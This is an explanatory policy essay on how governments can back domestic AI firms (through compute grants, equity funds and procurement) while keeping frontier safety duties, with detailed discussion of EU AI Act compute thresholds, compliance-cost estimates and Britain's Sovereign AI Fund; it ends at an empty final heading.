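# How national AI strategies can support domestic AI firms without weakening safety regulation

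## Domestic AI firms, frontier developers and the policies that affect both

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for how its country will develop, buy, use and regulate artificial intelligence. Over 60 countries have published one, as Samira Gazzane notes in the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), and a handful have backed theirs with public spending on computing infrastructure. Many of these governments want AI companies of their own, and many also want rules that keep AI from causing serious harm. The two aims are compatible in principle, but some policies help companies by loosening the rules, and others give officials a reason to enforce them gently.

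### The terms

Industrial policy is government action meant to build up particular industries or firms. In a 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said roughly that a sector deserves such support if it is foundational to economic growth, matters for national security, and will not get the necessary investment from private industry alone. *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, by Kak and West, places that speech in a longer history. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the US government paid directly for research and development in computing. In the 1990s, it cut back direct investment in semiconductors and helped its technology companies largely by sparing them regulation. Deregulation can therefore be a form of industrial policy, and part of its appeal is that it costs the treasury nothing.

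Safety regulation here means binding duties meant to prevent serious harm from AI, such as testing a model, reporting incidents, or obeying an order to stop a release. This excludes the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models by voluntary agreement with developers. It also excludes copyright and competition law, so a government that loosens copyright to please AI companies is not weakening safety regulation, even if the change is a mistake.

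A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A domestic AI firm is one based and mainly controlled in the country whose policy is under discussion.

Sovereign AI is the hardest of these terms to define. Here it means the aim of having AI capability that other countries or foreign firms cannot cut off, but Gazzane finds no global consensus on what it entails. She separates a defensive version, in which a country manages its dependence on others, from an offensive one, in which it spreads its own technology abroad to gain influence. Few countries can attempt the offensive version, and even the defensive one can be achieved to different degrees. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) reviews the academic literature and points out that a model hosted at home may still run on foreign chips and need foreign software and updates.

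### Why governments want firms of their own

Growth is the most familiar motive for supporting domestic AI firms. Governments expect AI to change much of the economy and want the resulting profits and jobs at home. The jobs argument is somewhat weaker than governments suggest, because Kak and West found that official promises of job creation from AI investment were often inflated and counted lower-paid and temporary work.

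Security of supply became a much more concrete worry in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models for a time. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarises an October interview with George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Williamson concluded from this that Britain should not depend solely on systems that others could restrict or switch off, and he named defence, critical infrastructure and healthcare as areas where AI is already built in. The institute cannot match the budgets of the big labs, so he proposed smaller, nationally owned models that start-ups could use.

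A government with a tolerable alternative at home also has more bargaining power with foreign suppliers. It can hold out for better terms on price, access, data or safety. If hospitals and ministries run on one foreign company's model and nothing could replace it, that company can put pressure on the government by threatening to leave the market. A domestic alternative weakens the threat, so support for domestic firms can strengthen safety regulation as well as undermine it.

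### The gap in scale

Developing frontier AI is so expensive that few countries have a company near the frontier. Anthropic, a leading American developer, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on infrastructure and compute, the computing power used to train and run models.

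Mistral, a French company, is the closest Europe has to a frontier developer. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double its previous one, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral's own announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, describes this as the largest equity fundraising by any European technology company. Anthropic, whose operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, would spend that amount in less than three weeks.

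Test scores show a gap too, though a narrower one. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge, into a single Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts Anthropic's newest public model at 65, the highest of 74 models, against a median of 40 for comparable ones. Mistral's largest model, Mistral Large 4, scored 38 in October, but on an older version of the index, so the two scores cannot be compared directly. On that older version, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 55. Mistral Large 4 was about 20 points behind the leader, but *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it was still the best model from outside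 the United States and China.

The distance can also be measured in time. Mistral and Moonshot both release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

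These figures probably flatter the followers. Raschka himself notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The choice of test matters as well. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8–10 months on private ones, a pattern one would expect if developers tune their models to public tests or if the questions leak into training data. Something similar happened in October when Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12. (The new version also swapped in different tests, so privacy may not account for all of the change.)

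Whether the lag is three months or ten, it is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. A rule that exempts firms trailing by that much would exempt models that would have been at the frontier less than a year earlier, along with any dangerous abilities that worried legislators then.

### Four kinds of domestic firm

"Domestic AI firms" covers at least four sorts of business, and safety rules reach each of them differently.

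Safety rules affect would-be frontier developers, such as Mistral, most directly. Mistral describes Large 4 as a model of 1 trillion parameters, its largest and most capable to date. Some safety laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which stricter rules apply to a model or its developer. A company trying to catch up with the frontier is by definition trying to train models large enough to fall under such rules. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but open weights can't be recalled once outsiders have downloaded them, so any check has to come before release. Would-be frontier developers have the strongest reason to ask for exemptions, but there are very few of them.

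Far more companies build products on other companies' models than train frontier models themselves. A start-up selling software to law firms or clinics typically rents a frontier model or adapts an open-weight one. It is subject to rules on how AI may be used in medicine or hiring, but not to duties on frontier training. It often benefits from strict testing of the underlying model, because it has little means of inspecting the model itself and its customers will blame it for the model's faults. Its larger fear is losing access to the model. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes Mistral pitching to businesses worried about losing access.

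Chip and data-centre firms sell hardware and computing capacity to AI developers. Duties to test models or report incidents barely apply to them, and safety rules affect them mostly indirectly, because a rule that slows their customers' training runs also slows their sales. They sometimes own stakes in developers too. Samsung Electronics led Mistral's latest funding round, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the one before, and Nvidia is also an investor. Governments can help these firms substantially without changing any safety duties, as the United States did with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises domestic semiconductor manufacturing.

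AI assurance firms test, audit and certify AI systems, often as independent businesses. Safety regulation brings them customers, so weakening testing duties to support the domestic AI industry takes business away from the assurance firms within it.

So domestic firms do not all need the same things. A government that hears mostly from its one aspiring frontier developer will get that company's view of what domestic firms need, when start-ups and auditors might have said the opposite.

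### Countries whose domestic firms are the frontier

In the United States and China, the domestic firms and the frontier developers are the same companies. When Artificial Analysis published its rebuilt index in late October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, Google came next, and Moonshot had the best open-weight model.

A government's conflict of interest in regulating frontier AI depends on whether the developers are domestic. In Britain and France, strict duties on the most capable models fall mainly on American companies. The British and French governments are tempted to exempt the one or two domestic firms large enough to qualify, and they worry that foreign firms will withhold their products. In the United States, the same duties fall on companies that supply a large share of the country's investment and support much of its claim to lead the world in technology.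 The country has no small domestic challenger to exempt, so a debate about helping domestic firms becomes a debate about whether to regulate frontier developers at all. However, the US government has the advantage that these companies' headquarters, staff and much of their computing capacity are within its jurisdiction.

Chinese AI companies compete partly by releasing their models openly. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains how a shortage of compute can then help a model spread. A safety rule that restricted the release of weights would harm such a company more than it would harm Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell access to closed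 models.

### How support can weaken safety rules

Support for domestic AI firms can weaken safety regulation in four ways: relaxed rules, a state that owns or promotes what it regulates, dependence on foreign suppliers, and unequal access to ministers.

Support for domestic AI firms weakens safety regulation most directly when a government relaxes the rules by exempting small companies, raising a threshold, or postponing the start of a duty. This at least happens in public, because the change appears in a legal text and opponents can argue about it before it takes effect.

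State ownership of an AI developer can weaken safety enforcement without any change to the law. Mistral's investors include Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, and the UK has a Sovereign AI Fund. Once a state holds shares in a developer, a large fine or an order to halt a release lowers the value of a public asset. Promotion without ownership can have a similar effect, because a minister who has championed a company will be reluctant to announce that its model failed a safety test. In both cases, outsiders will struggle to detect that regulators have held back. A small stake is weak evidence of influence, though, and the French and Luxembourg holdings do not show that either government has been lenient with Mistral.

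Foreign suppliers can withhold services from a government that depends on them. Tran lists what a public service must do to leave a cloud provider: rewrite its applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services, rebuild its customised models and retrain its staff. The difficulty of switching gives a government a motive to accommodate the supplier, including on safety duties. Support for domestic firms is supposed to reduce this dependence, but sometimes it only shifts it to another part of the supply chain. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres on 3,800 Nvidia chips. Mistral therefore still needed an American company to sell the hardware and the US government to allow the sale.

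Unequal access to ministers affects what the government believes. Officials learn what firms need largely by asking them, and companies with staff for that purpose answer more often and at greater length than a ten-person start-up can. If the imbalance lasts, it can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. A 2024 study by Mügge, cited by Tran, found that European debate about AI sovereignty has generally given more weight to independence and competitiveness than to citizens' control, which may indicate whose concerns get through. However, this is evidence about how officials and politicians talk, and only weak evidence about who took part in their discussions.

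### The case against picking AI firms at all

Some critics argue that governments could avoid most of these problems by staying out. Adam Thierer makes this case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a cut of profits. Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which company or technical approach will turn out best, and that competition reveals this as most of them fail. He expects a state that owns part of the industry to choose which firms to support on political grounds.

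He is criticising ownership, but his reasoning also applies to any grant or contract that singles out a company. Kak and West, of the AI Now Institute, raise a related doubt from the opposite side of politics. They argue that in an industry this concentrated, public money tends to reinforce the position of the companies that already dominate, and that the US programmes they examined had no clear account of what public good the spending was for. Gazzane makes the more practical objection that most countries would do better to invest where they already have an advantage and rely on trusted partners for the rest, instead of building every layer themselves.

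These arguments make a strong case against trying to create a national frontier developer from scratch. Few treasuries could come near $895 billion, and a government that spent even a hundredth of that on one company would be making a very large bet on its own judgement. The arguments are less convincing on security of supply. When Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, competition among American labs would not have helped a hospital in Leeds. Subsidy may be unnecessary where customers will pay for their own protection against such a cut-off, and Mistral's sales pitch suggests that some already do. But a private buyer protects only itself and has no reason to pay for the resilience of a country's hospitals or power grid. There is therefore a case for limited public support, closer to Williamson's small national models than to a rival for Anthropic.

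Thierer's argument also does not support companies that want lighter safety duties. The alternatives to ownership that he prefers include "generally applicable regulations", which bind every firm alike. Officials who exempt a domestic champion from such rules are choosing a winner just as much as if they gave it money.

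## What safety rules cost small and large firms

The same safety rule costs small firms more relative to their size. Writing a risk-management procedure, for example, takes about the same work whether a company has ten customers or ten million. This is probably the best argument domestic firms have for lighter rules, and a government that wants to keep its safety rules needs to answer it.

### The fixed-cost argument

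Suppose a safety duty costs £2 million a year for a few specialists, an outside audit and some legal advice. A firm with £10 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on the duty. If its profit was a tenth of revenue before the duty, a £1 million profit would become a £1 million loss. For Anthropic, £2 million is about 0.015% of a single quarter's revenue ($17 billion, or roughly £13 billion).

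The gap is wider than these percentages show. A large developer already employs lawyers, security engineers and people who test models, so it would spend part of the £2 million even without the rules. A start-up has to hire these people or have its founders do the work instead of developing the product.

But some costs grow with the firm. A company with more users will usually have more incidents to report, and one that releases more models has more testing to do. The £2 million figure is also invented. And the argument holds only if the duty applies to the small firm, while frontier safety rules usually don't apply to small firms.

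### Cost estimates for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Most available cost figures are for the high-risk duties, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

One popular figure for the cost of complying with AI rules is €400,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives it as the upper end for some types of system and credits a 2024 article by Koh and colleagues, but the figure was already in use in 2021. That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, wrote that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy a single high-risk system. The primary source is a 2021 study by Renda and colleagues for the European Commission, *Study to Support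 an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. It puts the cost of setting up a quality-management system (a firm's internal procedures for checking its own compliance) at €193,000 to €330,000, with upkeep of €71,400 a year. The top of that range plus one year's upkeep comes to €401,400.

The claim that the Act adds 17% to the cost of AI comes from the same study. Renda and colleagues broke each duty into tasks, estimated the hours and multiplied them by a wage. They calculated that duties such as documentation, human oversight and data checks would add €29,277 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop.

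Both numbers are for a firm that has done none of this work already. Members of the study team later pointed out that the 17% applied only to such firms and only to high-risk systems, which the team expected to be 5–15% of AI applications. A firm needs just one quality-management system, however many products it sells.

*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a higher 2024 estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, of roughly $600,000 in initial costs and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. For the firm with £10 million in revenue, that would be about 4–5% in the first year, which is painful but far below 20%.

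All such estimates are uncertain. California officially estimated that a risk-assessment rule would require 120 hours of work in the first year. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, compared that figure with estimates from language models told to act as compliance officers, two of which projected 400–580 hours. The models' estimates are not obviously better evidence than the regulator's, but the gap gives some idea of how much these figures depend on assumptions.

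The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed public estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The table below adds up its figures for internal tests, external tests and paperwork.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Cost of complying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
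| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises more than thirtyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the cost of complying less than doubles. Compliance therefore takes a larger share of smaller investments, consistent with the fixed-cost argument, but the cost is small for every firm. The Future Society assumed five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries, longer testing for larger models, and a second external evaluation after a failed first one.

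The estimate may be too low. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time. It based the estimate on a European Parliament draft instead of the final law, and it left out cybersecurity, which may well be the most expensive duty. Its percentages also look small partly because it counted the full price of chips, which a developer can reuse for the next model.

Renting chips gives a different estimate. Epoch AI calculates the cost of training compute by multiplying the chip-hours needed by the hourly rent. If chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed and rent for $1.50–$3 an hour, the ranges Epoch AI uses, 10^25 FLOP costs about $12–56 million. The Future Society's €0.98 million would then be roughly 2–9% of the cost of the final training run.

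Newer estimates of what frontier safety duties cost are scarce. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to compliance published in 2025, says only that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". But the conclusion for the largest firms holds even if The Future Society's estimate was a hundred times too low and complying costs €140 million per model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the duty would come to less than 2% of that. For Mistral, it would be nearly 5% of the €3 billion it raised in September, which might slow a challenger down but seems unlikely to stop one.

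### What happened to small firms under the GDPR

The best evidence on how a demanding technology law affects small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It applies to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with few concessions for smaller ones.

Venture investment in the EU fell after the GDPR took effect, at least for a while. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the change. In an early version of their results, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The comparison covers only a few months and assumes that the two markets would otherwise have moved together, a strong assumption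 in a year when American venture funding was booming.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit and cut the launch of new ones by half. The fall in launches is more worrying than the exits, because many of the apps that left had hardly any users, while nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become valuable.

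At first, the law also helped the largest technology suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after enforcement began, use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

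The GDPR is a fairly good comparison for duties on high-risk AI systems. Those duties apply to start-ups as well as large companies, and a hospital worried about its own liability may prefer a supplier with a large compliance department, much as the websites did. The comparison is poor for frontier safety duties, because they apply to a small number of developers, and a start-up that builds on someone else's model pays for none of the required testing. None of the three studies tried to weigh these costs against the privacy people gained. If anything, the GDPR is evidence for limiting expensive duties to the firms that create the largest risks, which is the purpose of a threshold.

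### How compute thresholds work

Most frontier safety laws set their threshold in training compute. For many language models, a simple approximation gives the amount:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

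A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is 3.6 × 10^25. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market or society. The smaller model stays below that line, at 63% of it, and the larger one is 3.6 times over. (Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 were about these two sizes.)

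The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two tiers. The lower tier covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text. Their developers must document the model, give that information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models can skip the documentation. The Stack reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this lower threshold and another 126 that may be above it.

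Developers in the upper tier, above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training has finished. It can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks, but it must prove this and cannot rely on the safeguards it has added.

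Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This limit is proportionally heavier for small firms, because the €15 million figure applies to any firm with turnover below €500 million. For a company with €10 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is one and a half times that revenue. Actual fines may be lower, and the Commission has promised "particular consideration" to companies releasing their first model in the upper tier.

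### Which domestic firms are over the line

The American frontier developers are well past 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models above that level, and all of these are now old.

Mistral is very probably over the 10^25 FLOP threshold too. The formula is hard to apply to Large 4, because many models with a trillion parameters use only a fraction of them for each token, and only that fraction counts. The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At the speed of an Nvidia H100 and the 50% utilisation in the Commission's worked example, Mistral's 3,800 chips would reach the threshold in about 62 days, and newer chips would take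 less time. Epoch AI had already estimated that Mistral Large 2, a much smaller model from 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

No British-controlled company is publicly known to have trained a model of this size. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. If Britain adopted the EU's threshold now, the direct cost to British-controlled firms would therefore be close to zero.

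Most domestic firms modify other companies' models, and the Commission has a separate test for them. A firm becomes legally responsible for a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A start-up that trains the model further on a billion tokens of legal documents uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold.

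A firm that passes the one-third threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary for its own changes only. But if the original model was in the upper tier, the modified one is too, and the firm takes on the full set of safety duties. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of the cutoff for that model's tier, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the upper tier. The Commission expects few firms to reach these thresholds for now.

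### Where compute thresholds fail

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, better data and algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding tests in January 2025.

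Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, for example by letting it reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU's threshold does not account for this. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe this as one of four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below the threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

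Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a bigger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the compute used to train the new model and to generate any private training data, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. The new model can therefore gain abilities from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and still fall in the lower tier. This matters for industrial policy because distillation is the cheapest way for a firm to catch up.

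Regulators also depend on what developers tell them. The Commission allows a 30% error margin, so a company could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.17 × 10^25. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check such reports.

Rules that apply only above a certain size can also give firms a reason to stay small. In France, many labour duties begin when a company hires its 50th employee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, found a pile-up of firms just below that threshold. It estimated that the duties acted like a 2.3% tax on labour and, given France's rigid wages, cost the economy about 3.4% of GDP. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, found that firms just below the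 threshold responded to market growth with less innovation than other firms did. It estimated that this reduced total innovation in France by about 5.4%. Some of the pile-up may reflect how firms report their size rather than their actual size, since economists at the French statistical office found a weaker pile-up in social-security records than in tax returns.

A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives a developer a similar reason to stop training just below it. But it does not penalise growth in the same way, because a company below the threshold can hire as many people and sign up as many customers as it likes. Staying below it is also a poor strategy for any firm hoping to reach the frontier, where the cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, according to figures in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). The incentive to stay below is strongest for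 firms that want a decent mid-sized model, and a frontier safety law has little reason to cover most of them.

### Revenue and capability thresholds

A revenue threshold addresses the fixed-cost argument because it exempts firms that cannot afford the duty. Revenue is also easy to check from audited accounts, but it has almost nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. A well-funded start-up can train a very capable model before it has sold anything, and if it publishes the weights, its low revenue does not limit the harm. California combines revenue and compute thresholds, placing extra duties on developers that pass both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains.

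Capability thresholds come closest to what legislators care about. A duty might begin, for instance, when a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. But the model has to be tested to find out whether the duty applies, so a pure capability threshold requires testing from every firm, including the small ones it was supposed to exempt. Firms also get the result only after they have paid for training.

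That leaves compute as an easy-to-apply first filter, with capability tests for the models it catches. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* recommends roughly this approach, and the AI Act's is similar. The Act's legal criterion is capability, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Commission can also place a model below that line in the upper tier. In principle, this covers distilled models and efficient ones like DeepSeek's, but the Commission would have to identify them first.

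The current dispute is over where to set the threshold for the upper tier. According to interface, a European technology think tank, the people who drafted the code of practice thought this tier should include 5–15 companies at any time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 in April 2025 and forecast 103–306 by the end of 2028, or 45–148 if the threshold were 10^26. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*), and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

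There is a fair case for raising the compute threshold, because one that covers hundreds of models overstretches a regulator's staff and reaches smaller and smaller companies as chips get cheaper. But models that trail the frontier can still be dangerous, unless defences have improved in the meantime. A threshold of 10^26 would probably exempt Mistral, whose 3,800 chips would need about 20 months to reach that figure at H100 speed, or about eight months if they were two and a half times as fast. If Mistral's latest model can do serious harm, Europe would be giving up the tests to save the company about €1 million per model, on The Future Society's estimate. It would be safer for governments to cover that cost.

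## Public funding, computing power and government purchasing

A government can give domestic firms money, computing power, contracts, visas or data without changing any safety duty. Britain has offered all five since April 2026, mostly through the Sovereign AI Fund, which launched with £500 million for British AI start-ups.

The UK government's launch announcement for the package, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, also promises start-ups "routes into new approaches to regulation". This could mean little more than help with paperwork, or it could mean a place in a regulatory sandbox, where firms test products under supervision and temporarily relaxed or adapted rules.

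### Buying shares in start-ups

Like a venture-capital firm, the Fund buys shares in young companies at market prices alongside private investors. Its website (Sovereign AI, *Backing British AI Startups*) puts each investment at £1 million to £10 million, and its strategy (Sovereign AI, *From investment to sovereignty*, 2026) has the same upper limit. The site's search-engine summary gives £20 million, so the limit may have changed. The government has also described a £282 million offer from Sovereign AI for research and development. If that comes out of the £500 million, about £218 million is left for shares, enough for about 22 investments of £10 million.

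£10 million is a lot of money for a start-up but very little for a company trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic spends that much on operating expenses in less than two hours.

In return, the state gets a share of any profit and a small shareholder's influence. The Fund's fifth investment was in OLIX, a London chip designer worth more than $1 billion, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. At that valuation, £10 million buys a little over 1% of the company. Such a small stake limits the conflict of interest that comes with state ownership, because a fine on the company would cost the taxpayer almost nothing. But it also leaves the state unable to stop the other shareholders from selling the company abroad. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) that the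 government would judge the Fund partly on how well it anchors important companies in the UK, and a 1% stake gives it little power to do that.

Any fund that invests in start-ups has to expect losses, but a successful company can pose a more awkward problem. If an American firm buys it, the Treasury would make a profit but the country would lose the capability it had paid to build. The risk is greatest when a company needs far more than £10 million to expand. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* argues that Britain has had enough money for new companies and too little for growing ones. Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* reports that a speaker in the House of Lords made much the same complaint in June. The Fund says it usually invests early, so it is mostly adding money at the stage where Britain was least short of it.

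### Grants of computing power

The Fund also gives start-ups free computing time on the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. Each company can receive up to 1 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). At the rental prices Epoch AI uses, $1.50–$3 an hour, the largest grant is worth about £1.1–2.3 million.

The first six recipients included Cosine, which makes coding software for defence, and two companies building AI models for biology. In exchange, the state obtained a right of first refusal on later investment in several of them, so the Fund can buy shares in a future offer before outsiders can. Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund* reports five such deals. These rights let the state invest more but not veto a sale.

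The size of the model a company could train with the maximum grant depends partly on chip speed. An Nvidia H100-generation chip, the kind in Isambard-AI, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A well-run training job might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

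The grant's million GPU hours would yield a seventh of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, enough to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Even at the chips' full peak speed, which no real training run reaches, the grant would yield only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistral's 3,800 chips would complete a million GPU hours in 11 days.

So support on this scale will rarely create a company that frontier safety rules would cover. A start-up would need seven full grants, all spent on one model, to reach the EU's threshold, and about 70 to reach the 10^26 FLOP in California's law. It could get there by raising private money, but by then it would be a much richer company. A minister who hears that frontier rules would crush the start-ups the state has just backed can safely reply that the rules would not apply to most of them. (The EU's lighter tier of duties might.)

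But a model below the threshold can still be dangerous. Less than two and a half full grants would have been enough to train DeepSeek's V3, and models trained on biological data may raise safety questions at a much smaller scale than language models do. Twig Bio, one of the six, is building a model to design microbial strains for manufacturing. Nothing suggests that its work is hazardous, but a training-compute threshold is a poor test of whether it is. Grant contracts could require testing where the law does not.

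Free compute for firms can also crowd out other users, including the university researchers who need Isambard-AI. The machine has 5,448 chips, so one maximum grant uses all of it for nearly eight days. In April, the Fund was in talks with about 30 more firms. If each got the maximum on Isambard-AI, together they would occupy it for seven and a half months, though most will presumably get much less. Isambard-AI, like Mistral's data centres, also runs on Nvidia chips, so the grants do not reduce dependence on American hardware.

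### Compute programmes in the EU, India and Canada

Other governments charge for computing time or distribute it differently. By October 2025, the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", centres built around public supercomputers that start-ups and small firms can use free of charge. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion). By late 2025, the mission had some 38,000 chips and rented them out at around 65 rupees an hour. At that price, an Indian firm would pay about $750,000 for what a British one gets free. Charging gives firms a reason not to waste computing time, but even a subsidised price may keep out the youngest companies. Canada's 2024 compute strategy set aside up to C$2 billion, including up to C$300 million to help smaller firms buy computing time.

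None of this would usually take a small firm past 10^25 FLOP, but the EU's planned "gigafactories" might. The EU plans up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. At the speed used above, a company with a tenth of one gigafactory would reach the threshold in about a month. South Korea's support might also take a firm past the threshold, because it is concentrated on a few model developers. A government that concentrates its compute in this way is more likely to have to regulate a developer it has equipped.

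### The AI Hardware Plan and promises to buy

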